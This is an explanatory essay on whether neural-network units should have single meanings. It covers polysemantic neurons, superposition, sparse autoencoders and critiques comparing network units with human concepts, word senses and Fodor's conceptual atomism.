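# Human Concepts, Polysemy and the Demand for Single-Meaning Units in Neural Networks

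## What a single-meaning unit is, and how words, senses and concepts differ

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial-intelligence research, try to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts do. A network is a series of layers that do arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and each number in the output is the activation of one artificial neuron. Researchers feed a trained network many inputs, note which neurons become active, and try to attach a description to each one, such as "a curve", "a dog's snout" or "text in Arabic". This is far easier if every part needs only one description, and much of the field now treats having one meaning per part as a goal. Critics reply that human concepts and words do not have single meanings in any strict sense, so researchers are holding networks to a standard that human minds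 have never met. Judging that reply requires clear definitions, because people on both sides use "meaning", "concept" and "feature" for several different things.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The usual example of a neuron with several meanings is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined it with feature visualization, a technique in which a computer adjusts an image to make a neuron fire more strongly. The resulting pictures contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The paper argued from them that the neuron was not responding to some subtle property shared by all three, such as a curve or sheen.

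A "unit" is any element of a network that someone tries to interpret, whether a neuron or one of the other elements described below. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, as 4e:55 does. The practical complaint about polysemantic units is that they make the connections between units hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, their connection stands for 25 possible relations between meanings, too many to consider one by one.

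Whether a neuron fits that definition depends on what counts as "unrelated." InceptionV1 also has neurons that detect dog heads facing left and others that detect dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. These later neurons also respond to more than one case, but Olah and colleagues call them "multifaceted" in a good sense and keep "polysemantic" for neurons like the one that responds to cats and cars. Most people will agree at once because they already have a category, dog heads, that includes both cases.

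### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues found a possible explanation for neurons like 4e:55 in how InceptionV1 represents cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads that signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear in the same picture.

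In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed this suggestion into a detailed hypothesis. They treated a layer's *n* activations as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a feature (some property of the input that the network represents) as a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers as about 0.31 of each neighbour and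 about −0.81 of the other two. The network's final step turns negative numbers into zero, and a small negative offset can remove much of the 0.31. Serious errors arise only when several features are active together, which is rare if each is usually absent. On this account some polysemantic neurons are inevitable, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks.

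A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the *i*-th direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, which is never negative, is the strength of that direction for this input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the $f_i$, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each input with few active entries. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this to a small language model whose middle layer had 512 neurons. One of those neurons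 responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a dictionary of 4,096 entries, they found one for Arabic script. Its direction was spread over at least 27 neurons, and no single neuron matched it. Papers commonly call the dictionary entries "features". DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* argues for "SAE latent" instead, because the usual name assumes that the entries correspond to something the network itself uses.

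A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to train language models that had no superposition, but even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons remained polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a model with a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The model must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A exactly right and must guess among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, although one neuron is hardly a case of features packed along overlapping directions.

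A neuron may also mix several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. This happens when the network stores features along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Rotating the axes to match those directions would separate the features.

Some units only look polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth blur on the other, apparently as a cue to where an object ends. These "high-low frequency detectors" confused Olah and colleagues until they recognized the pattern, which then seemed simple. Someone who didn't recognize it might have concluded that the images that activated these neurons had nothing in common.

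### How researchers decide that a unit has one meaning

The basic way to check whether a unit has a single meaning is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly and see whether one description fits them all. Bricken and colleagues had a human annotator do a version of this and score the results on a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. For SAE latents, which the annotator judged in bands of activation strength, the median score was 12, which meant a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis.

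They then gave the job to a language model, Claude. It read examples of text on which a unit was active, wrote an explanation, and used the explanation to make 540 predictions of the unit's activation on text it had not seen. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and latents again did significantly better than neurons. In another test, Claude used each explanation to guess which words the unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while chance would give 50%.

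A unit seems to respond more consistently to one thing than it really does if we look only at its strongest activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the small model's training text, but 81% of the text on which the Arabic latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew their samples from the whole range of activations.

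Human ideas of "one thing" enter when a latent's label can't be checked mechanically. The researchers could check the Arabic label this way because the script has its own range of character codes, and for a latent that responds to DNA sequences they could model the text as random strings of A, T, C and G. But they chose those latents because they were easy to check, and they admit that such a rule would be hard to write for most others, such as a latent for text about fantasy games. In those cases the judge has to rely on a sense of what belongs under the label, and a language model used as the judge learned its categories from human writing.

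The prediction test also does not show whether a unit has a single meaning. The description "cat faces, car fronts or cat legs" would predict the behaviour of neuron 4e:55 quite well. It fails as a description of a monosemantic unit only because someone judges that the three items are not one thing.

### Word form, word sense, concept, neuron

Arguments about single meanings tend to slide between four levels. Take the English word "bank".

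A word form is a string of letters or sounds. A language model that reads "bank" as a single token (one item of its fixed vocabulary) receives the same token whether the sentence is about money or a river. A word sense is one of the meanings a form can have in context, and "bank" has at least two, the financial institution and the side of a river. A concept is the mental representation a person uses to sort things and think about them, though psychologists disagree about what such a representation contains. Concepts do not depend on a particular word. Someone who speaks only French has a concept of riverbanks and another of financial institutions, but no single word for both. A physical neuron is a cell in a brain, and its rough counterpart in a neural network is a unit. Word forms, senses and concepts do not determine what any one neuron does. A thought about a riverbank could involve a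 great many neurons, each of which could also take part in other thoughts.

Words, senses and concepts are harder to separate for "paper". This single word form has several clearly related senses, including the material, a newspaper, the company that publishes the newspaper, and an academic article. It is an open empirical question how many concepts a person has for these senses. There may be one for each sense, or one broad concept that context narrows. Either way, a neuron that became active for both newspapers and wrapping paper would not show that the person confuses them.

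Confusing words, senses and concepts leads to bad arguments. The word "bank" has two senses, but it does not follow that anything in a brain or a network has two meanings. Whether a unit that fires on every occurrence of "bank" counts as monosemantic depends on how we describe units. It does if we describe them by word form, because "the word *bank*" covers every case, but classifying by sense shows that the unit responds to two unrelated things.

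Bricken and colleagues found that small sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries contain many latents that each fire on one token and seem to fire on every instance of it. In larger dictionaries, such latents split into several, each for the same token in a different context. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in various contexts. A latent for "the" and a latent for "the" in mathematical prose can both count as monosemantic, although the second is more specific.

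The terms for activations and for words are similar and easily confused. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses "polysemantic" and "monosemantic" for activations inside a model, and "polysemous" and "monosemous" for words. Its example of a polysemous word is "space", which can mean outer space or the gap between someone's teeth.

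### Homonymy, polysemy and vagueness

Linguists distinguish several ways in which one word can cover different things. In homonymy one form has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does, and dictionary makers usually give each meaning its own entry. In polysemy the meanings are different but related, as with "paper", and they go under one entry. In vagueness, as linguists use the term in this contrast, there is a single meaning that leaves some detail open. A riverbank may be steep or shallow, but nobody thinks "bank" has a steep sense and a shallow sense. (Philosophers more often use "vague" for words with borderline cases, such as "tall".)

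The line between homonymy and polysemy depends on whether one goes by a word's history or by how speakers understand it. "Bank" is a textbook homonym, but its financial and river meanings are historically related. English took the financial word from the Italian *banco*, a moneylender's bench, which came from a Germanic word related to the source of "bank" in the river sense. Most speakers today feel no connection between the two meanings, and dictionary makers often defer to them.

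The zeugma test is used to distinguish separate senses from vagueness. Zeugma is the jarring effect of using one word in two ways in the same sentence, as in "The bank raised its fees and is covered in reeds." The effect suggests that "bank" has two senses. "Both banks are overgrown, though one is steep and the other shallow" is not jarring, as one would expect if the riverside sense of "bank" leaves steepness open.

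The test works well on clear cases and badly on disputed ones. "The paper got soaked in the rain and has sacked its editor" sounds like a joke, so the copy and the company seem to be two senses. Yet most readers accept "The paper on the doormat has got thinner since it sacked its editor", which also refers to both the copy and the company. "The paper is badly argued and printed far too small" doesn't jar either, although an argument has no print size. A jarring sentence is therefore some evidence of separate senses, but the absence of a jolt is only weak evidence of a single sense. The result also depends on the sentence's wording, and speakers disagree about what jars. Since the test can't reliably separate the senses of "paper", we shouldn't expect someone reading a unit's top activations to be able to tell, for every unit, whether it has a single meaning.

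Still, these terms can roughly classify the examples from InceptionV1. The cat-and-car neuron is like a homonym. The dog-head neuron, which responds whichever way the head faces, is more like a vague word. A unit that corresponds to polysemy, such as one that responds to both newspaper companies and sheets of newsprint, would be a harder case.

### What interpretability researchers mean by "concept"

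The field's own definitions do not settle the awkward case. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and were not confident in any of them. The loosest, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as it counts "cat", though "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. A second defines features as the human-understandable concepts present in the input. They rejected it because a network may detect something that people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that helps AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, predict how proteins fold. They settled provisionally on a third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It has the advantage of not depending on what people understand, but nobody can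 look up what a sufficiently large network would do.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify, but a concept "need not admit a natural human description". Recognising a concept may take context, as the survey's example of "bank" shows. Once the sentence makes clear that the word refers to a financial institution, the concept should stay reasonably stable from one text to another. Under this definition, concepts are at the level of word senses rather than word forms, and only some are human-readable.

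Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept may not depend on human descriptions, but the evidence that a unit has only one concept mostly does. They describe findings of neurons that respond to several concepts which "appear unrelated from a human perspective", and they use "feature" for a representation of a human-interpretable concept. They also note that most research deals with concepts people can readily understand.

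The definitions also differ on whether the things a polysemantic unit responds to must be unrelated. For Olah and colleagues, they must be. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) refers to "semantically distinct contexts". In the formal definition of Barez and colleagues, two distinct concepts are enough, provided that the neuron is strongly active for both and that changing its activation affects the model's behaviour in connection with both. Cats and cars are both unrelated and distinct. Newspaper companies and newsprint are related, so a unit that responds to both is not polysemantic by Olah and colleagues' definition, but it can be by Barez and colleagues' if the company and the newsprint are counted as two concepts.

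## The argument that human concepts would fail the single-meaning test

Critics of the single-meaning standard doubt that judgements about which things are unrelated, or merely distinct, have much basis, because ordinary human concepts do no better under the same test. Smith (2024) gives the fullest version of this criticism in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith worked on interpreting language models at DeepMind, and a large part of his job involved sparse autoencoders, a method he criticises in the essay. The opinions in the essay are his own.

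### What Smith thinks the field assumes

Smith accepts the common view that many of the things a network represents have their own directions, but he sees much less evidence for the stronger view that everything does. He calls a further belief the monosemanticity assumption, which is that each of those directions stands for something a person could understand in isolation. His more careful version is that every variable in the network has a single meaning in a good description of the model. He warns, however, that "a single meaning" is imprecise.

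A network could store everything as directions and still violate the monosemanticity assumption. Smith's example is a loop counter, a number that a computer program can use to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a simple job but matches nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a unit like this, a researcher who read only the texts that activated it would probably find no pattern and mark it as uninterpretable.

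Smith cares about the assumption because a safety plan depends on it. If a network computes entirely with directions, and every direction has one clear meaning, then a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model, and people could search the catalogue for anything dangerous. He thinks few would defend that picture outright, but that researchers often work as if it were true, for instance when they rank units by how easily someone can explain the inputs that activate them.

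It is hard even to say which concepts are simple. Smith asks whether "dog", which seems simple, is really a compound of the various breeds, whether "greyhound" is simple too, and whether one is simpler than the other. It is also unclear whether a network should have a separate unit for greyhounds or a variation on its dog unit. Smith then applies the network term "monosemantic" to words, asking whether any English word has only one meaning. He offers no candidates, and good ones are scarce; even "greyhound" is also the name of an American bus company.

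A larger dictionary of directions can pass the single-meaning test without matching the units the model uses. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three units for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). A large enough SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, although the model has only six units. Someone reading the activations could give each latent a short label, such as "red triangle", and would judge all nine monosemantic, but the original six would pass too. Smith compares such a catalogue to the mind of Funes, a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and cannot see why the result is not a number system.

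He then asks whether we would expect every feature in a human mind, or in an insect's mind if the human example is too ambitious, to map onto a simple concept. If we do not expect this of people or animals, he asks, why should it be true of AI models?

### Meaning as use in the network

Smith also objects to giving a unit one definition that holds throughout the network. Adapting Wittgenstein's remark about words, he says the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and he sees no reason for that use to be the same everywhere.

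Smith's example comes from using SAEs to study how Pythia, a family of open language models, handles sentences with relative clauses. In "The keys that the man lost are on the table", for instance, the model has to choose "are" to agree with "keys", although "man" is nearer. Various latents seemed to track whether the noun was singular or plural. But their dashboards, which display the text that activates a latent across a whole dataset, suggested that many had a more specific role in the examples that activated them most strongly. Smith thinks such a latent can still simply mean singular or plural within the circuit that makes the verb agree, and he does not conclude that the dashboard reveals its true meaning.

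Smith mentions this in passing and gives no counts or interventions. More detailed studies of the same kind of circuit give his point some support. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traced how noun-number detectors feed into later-layer "verb number promoters", which respond to anything that predicts a particular verb ending. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("the keys on the table are") share over 85% of their features, and many of the same features help detect both constructions. A grammarian would count these as two constructions, but a feature that detects both may have a single job in the circuit, registering that something comes between the subject and its verb.

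Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, intervened on such features in Pythia-70M. When they removed certain plural features from the subject in prompts like "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs, and the opposite intervention produced plural ones. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb, so several features could have similar dashboards, all full of plural nouns, but differ in whether they affect agreement. Features for singular nouns had less effect than those for plurals, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark.

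Some philosophers have a similar account of meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which an internal state's content depends on its function in the larger system, especially on how other parts of the system use it. On such a theory, a unit could have one meaning for one part of a network and a different meaning for another. Researchers could still investigate these meanings, rather than treat them as a matter of taste, by studying which parts read from the unit and what they do with the result.

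### Gates, *tarouf* and a neuron for recipes and erotica

*Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, that responds to both cooking instructions and erotic stories. The texts that activate it most strongly are mostly about cooking, and the erotic ones appear only in a longer list of examples. The writer called the neuron polysemantic and worried that an investigator might mistake it for a cooking neuron with an unexplained oddity. The writer thought the word "cream" linked the two subjects, although the erotic phrase quoted in the note does not contain it.

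About a week later, *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, evidently by the same writer, questioned the label itself. Its author had not really found neurons in GPT-2 XL that combined unrelated things. Many neurons instead represented something abstract but recognizable, such as the closing remarks of a sales email or fears like those in 5G conspiracy theories. In the author's view, even recipes and erotica share a theme of pleasure.

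One example in the post is a hypothetical culture with separate concepts for a gate that people walk through and a gate that vehicles use. Someone from that culture might see the English word "gate" as polysemantic, although English speakers see an obvious common core in it. A real example is the Persian *tarouf*, a custom of ritual politeness that has no single English word and takes several to describe. A Persian speaker might regard all of those words as polysemantic, presumably because each covers part of *tarouf* along with much else.

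The author suggests instead thinking of neurons as a palette of basic ideas that the network combines into more specific ones. The network might represent the Golden Gate Bridge by combining "suspension bridge", "San Francisco", "orange" and "steel", and klezmer by combining "traditional music", "Jewish" and something like a clarinet. The author would therefore call most such neurons "compositional" or "agglutinative" rather than polysemantic.

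One person's interpretation of neurons in one model is weak evidence of how common truly mixed neurons are, and a theme is easy to find after seeing the examples. If the recipe-and-erotica neuron really represents pleasure, it should also respond to hot baths, massages and holidays, but the post does not report testing this. If it does not respond to them, "pleasure" is only a name for recipes and erotica together.

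Still, an observer can miss a real theme, as Olah and colleagues at first did with the high-low frequency detectors. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is puzzled by a direction that tracks entropy. The commenter adds that people probably would not always immediately recognize the concepts other people think in.

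### The coherence argument

These examples can support three different conclusions: that the single-meaning test has no definite answer, that it is unfair, and that networks will probably fail it. The arguments for them are easy to run together, but they need different premises and different evidence. The coherence argument says that there is no fact about how many meanings a unit has:

1. The number of things a unit responds to depends on how finely we divide up its inputs.
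2. Neither the network nor the world makes one way of dividing them the right one.
3. A unit has a definite number of meanings only if there is a right way of dividing its inputs.
4. Therefore there is no fact about how many meanings a unit has.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. The examples of the dog and the greyhound, the coloured shapes and the two kinds of gate all support it, since in each case two ways of counting seem equally good. Barez and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity is especially vulnerable to the argument, because it requires only two distinct concepts, and "dog" and "greyhound" are distinct.

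In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that a complex system need not have one natural set of parts regardless of what we want to explain. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. The best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

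Defeating premise 2 would require a way to determine the right division without relying on an observer's own categories. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* partly provides one. It lists five criteria that researchers use: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. The same unit can pass one and fail another. The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Whether a unit is monosemantic can then be a matter of fact, but only once someone has chosen the level of detail. A supporter of the coherence argument can accept this and reply that we still make that choice.

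Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a criterion that makes no reference to human concepts. They prove that if at most *K* of a dictionary's directions are active at once, the directions and their combinations remain distinguishable as long as the largest overlap between any two directions, $\mu$, is small enough:

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

Overlap is measured with an inner product suited to the network's own activations. If ten directions can be active at once, the overlap must be below 1/19, or about 0.05. A "stability" score measures how nearly a dictionary meets this condition. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and type of SAE, stability had a rank correlation of 0.71 with manually assessed monosemanticity of the units. In individual models the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

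The criterion tests whether units can be told apart, not how many meanings each has. Hu and colleagues point out that a unit could satisfy it and still draw distinctions that match no human category. Premise 2 therefore still holds, but the correlation makes it harder to dismiss judgements of monosemanticity as mere habits of the people who make them, because those judgements partly follow the geometry of the network.

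Smith himself does not go as far as the argument's conclusion. He concedes that it "seems hard to deny" that one direction can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, and that a model might give an everyday concept like "dog" a simple representation. Bricken and colleagues' neuron for citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text is more mixed than their latent for Arabic script on any division of text anyone is likely to propose, so we can compare the two without first finding the right division. Proponents of the coherence argument can still claim that nobody knows where to draw the line at exactly one meaning, but not that all units are equally good or bad.

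### The fairness argument

If there were no facts at all about how many meanings a unit has, nobody could say that human minds fail the test. The fairness argument says that they do fail, so it needs at least the rough comparisons that Smith allows:

1. Human concepts do not each have a single meaning, and we do not expect every feature in a human or animal mind to have one either.
2. A standard that every known mind fails is too strict for an AI model.
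3. Therefore the single-meaning standard is too strict for an AI model.

Whether the argument works depends on what the standard in premise 2 is for. If someone claims that a network has no real concept of a dog because its dog unit also responds to wolves, the comparison with people is a good answer, since a person who mistakes a wolf for a dog still has a concept of dogs. Smith similarly wonders whether we would expect to find features for the objects of music theory in the mind of an illiterate musician, a description that fits some very accomplished musicians.

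But a standard can also be a requirement for inspection, which is what defenders of monosemanticity say they mean. To defeat premise 2, they would have to show that single-meaning units give inspectors something they need and cannot easily get another way. They could show, for example, that people catch a dangerous behaviour more reliably with such units than with polysemantic ones. The fact that human minds fail the test would not save the premise, because a brain could be just as hard to inspect.

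Premise 1 can be challenged more directly, because Wittgenstein's observation that "game" has no definition is about a concept and the "gate" example is about a word, while the test is about neurons. Even if every English word had several senses, recordings of human neurons that each respond to one thing across many different situations would be evidence against the claim about minds. Smith presents his view of human and insect minds as an expectation and cites no recordings.

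### The prediction argument

Smith's question about human and insect minds can also be a forecast. Read this way, it does not matter whether the test is fair, only whether networks are likely to pass it:

1. Working minds do not consist of parts that each stand for one simple concept.
2. Networks that learn to perform well are probably like working minds in this respect.
3. Therefore networks probably do not consist of such parts either.

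Premise 2 is the crucial step because it extends the argument from minds to networks. Smith supports it with the history of AI. He argues that deep learning succeeded largely because its models did not impose a structure on the world in advance, while approaches that did fell behind. He quotes Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This history makes it doubtful that a network's contents will match a tidy scheme that people designed beforehand. It is weaker evidence against single-meaning units, since a network that learns its own structure might still develop units with a single meaning each.

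Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that knowledge can be tacit. A chess player can know how a knight moves without having that rule written anywhere in the mind. The knowledge may instead be a collection of habits and abilities that together produce legal moves. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that had to consult an explicit rule before doing anything would need another rule for consulting the first, and so on forever. In a later review of his essay, Smith asked how the unit understands the concept if a model understands a concept by activating a unit for it. He said that he should have been more confident and that this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the strong feature hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

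The regress is a good reason to doubt that a catalogue of units could completely describe what a model knows, but it does not show that the units have several meanings. A model could have a unit that means only "knight" and still have no unit for the rule about how knights move.

The analogy between brains and networks is also weaker than the shared word "neuron" suggests. Solinsky and Pakhomov reject the analogy, citing work in which simulating a single biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. If that is right, we can infer little about one unit in a network from a fact about one brain cell. A supporter of premise 2 would have a better argument if they identified a pressure that acts on both brains and networks, such as the need to represent more things than there are neurons.

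Research on neural networks supports the prediction without assuming anything about minds. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally, even when a network has ample neurons for its features. SAEs are meant to separate the meanings, but Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) report in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that those which reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents often fail to learn monosemantic ones. However, an SAE is a model of a network, so its failure could be due to how it was trained.

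Decomposing a capable model into single-meaning units would refute the prediction, whatever turned out to be true of brains. Researchers would have to show that the units account for nearly all of the model's behaviour and check their descriptions of the units by intervention. Hu and colleagues have taken a step in that direction. On language models, their preferred type of SAE explained between 95% and 97% of the variance in activations on average, with stability scores above 98 out of 100. But the unexplained variance could still matter to what the model does, so these results do not show that the units account for nearly all of its behaviour.

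Hu and colleagues also compared their units with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using small elements of meaning called sememes. A single unit matched a sememe almost completely in only about 1% of cases, and most sememes needed more than six units. Some mismatches arose because the experts had left out entities that belonged under a sememe or included ones that did not seem to belong. The result counts against the idea that a network has one unit for each simple human concept, even when experts chose the concepts in advance. But Hu and colleagues interpret their units as finer-grained pieces of meaning, and a piece of a human concept could still be a single meaning.

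## The argument that the comparison with human concepts is mistaken

The coherence, fairness and prediction arguments all draw conclusions about units from claims about human concepts or words. Defenders of the single-meaning standard can resist this inference in four ways. They can say that they object only to units with unrelated contents, whereas the senses of most words are related. They can say that words have several meanings but concepts do not. They can treat the standard as something that people who inspect networks need, with no bearing on minds. Or they can give up the threshold and claim only that some units come closer to a single meaning than others.

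### Unrelated contents

Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explained Bricken and colleagues' work to a general audience. In the comments, Hollis Robbins suggested that poets could help the field. Robbins argued that the ambiguity of "fair" is the point of the line "My true love is fair", so perhaps researchers should stop looking for one meaning per sign. Alexander answered that polysemanticity in words and polysemanticity in neurons are "two totally different concepts/ideas".

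Bill Benzon agreed with him in *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023) and proposed a comparison with speech sounds instead. English has 38 to 49 sounds, depending on the variety, and Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle described them with only 14 features, such as whether a sound is nasal. Each sound has its own pattern of pluses and minuses across the 14 features, and each feature helps to define many sounds. Benzon suspects that neurons work in much the same way, so that each one helps to represent many things and only the whole pattern identifies any of them.

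This explains how a few neurons can represent many things, but it does not fit 4e:55, the neuron for cats and cars, well. Air escapes through the nose in all the nasal sounds (*m*, *n* and the *ng* in "sing"), so "nasal" is a single property they share, much as "dog head" covers heads that face left or right. Nobody has found such a property shared by cat faces and car fronts.

The unrelatedness reply relies on this difference. Unit 4e:55 resembles a homonym like "bank", while most words with several senses are more like "paper". Someone who knew "paper" only as the name of a material could probably work out what it means to write for a paper, but knowing that the unit responds to cat faces would not lead anyone to expect it to respond to car fronts too. If the standard rules out only unrelated contents, a unit whose contents were as closely related as the senses of "paper" would meet it,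 and so would most human words.

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a way to check whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. If neuron 4e:55 detects sleekness, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers can test this by generating many images that activate it strongly and looking for those animals. The article reports that experiments like this on similar neurons found only cats and cars, but it does not name the experiments. The suggestion that the recipe-and-erotica neuron detects "pleasure" still needs a test of this kind.

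Critics can reply that relatedness comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, gives "chicken", for the bird and its meat, as a typical polysemous word. But speakers disagree about which senses are related, and how people process words suggests a different line between homonymy and polysemy than intuition or history does. Judgements about units have the same problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice, and presents the two as plainly unrelated. A reader who knows Mallarmé's famous poem about a throw of the dice might see a connection.

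A harder example from Alexander is a latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary that responds to "God", mostly in religious text, and makes the model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". A deity and a film monster are unrelated in meaning, and the monster's name comes from the Japanese *Gojira*, a blend of the words for gorilla and whale. But if we go by spelling, the latent responds to one thing. Alexander guesses that a larger dictionary would have separate latents for God and Godzilla, and that later ones might separate God in Christianity, God in Judaism and God in philosophy. The first split would separate homonyms, but the later ones would separate ideas that most people consider closely related. Nothing in an SAE's training marks where the first kind of split ends and the second begins.

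The unrelatedness reply therefore works for clear cases like 4e:55 but doesn't settle how to treat a unit for newspaper companies and newsprint. Homonyms in human languages are also a problem for the reply, because "bank" would fail even this lenient version of the test unless the defender adds that nobody has a single concept covering both meanings.

### Words with several senses, concepts with one

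That addition can be generalized into the reply that words are polysemous but concepts are not. Someone who gives this reply can accept that words like "door" have several senses. In "She painted the door and walked through it", "the door" refers to a panel and "it" to an opening. Perhaps a person has one concept for the panel and another for the opening, and the word gives access to both. If units should be compared with concepts rather than words, the polysemy of English does not show that it is unreasonable to expect single-meaning units.

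The philosopher Jerry Fodor went much further in *Concepts* (1998), which defends conceptual atomism, the view that practically every concept we express with a single word is a mental symbol with no internal structure. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals. On Fodor's view, BROWN COW contains BROWN, so nobody can think the first without the second, but BACHELOR does not contain UNMARRIED, even though every bachelor is unmarried. Atomism is a minority view. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, note that most theories treat the concepts behind single words as structured, and that cognitive scientists sometimes call unstructured concepts "features", a word as ambiguous in their field as in interpretability.

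Part of Fodor's case against definitions is empirical. If understanding a word meant recovering its definition, sentences containing words with complicated definitions should be harder to understand, and he knew of no experiment that had found this. FATHER also does not seem harder to think than PARENT, although a father is by definition a male parent. Fodor rejects prototypes too, partly because a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

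If a concept has no parts, something outside it must determine what it is about. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, sets out Fodor's view that content consists entirely of lawful relations between the mind and the world. Roughly, COW is about cows because of a lawful connection between cows and that symbol, whatever the person believes about cows. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) points out that, on this view, someone could have COW without HERBIVORE, and WATCH could play an almost arbitrarily bizarre part in a person's reasoning and still be the same concept. That paper considers the case for atomism inconclusive. Reference settles what a concept is about, but two different concepts can share a reference. Fodor treats beliefs about the Morning Star and the Evening Star as different because they involve different symbols, although both are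 about Venus.

Fodor claims that there is "no such thing as polysemy". He is answering the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had compared sentences such as "Susan kept the money" and "Sam kept the crowd happy". Jackendoff argued that "keep" has the same definition in both, roughly "cause a state that endures over time", but applies to possession in the first and to a property of the crowd in the second. Fodor asks whether "cause" means the same thing in both cases. If it does not, the definition cannot explain why "keep" seems to mean the same thing in both. If it does because "cause" has its own definition, the same question arises about the words in that definition. If "cause" always means cause without needing a definition, then "keep" can always mean keep in the same way. The sentences differ, he says, because having money differs from a crowd's being happy, and we do not need a second meaning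 of "keep" to explain that.

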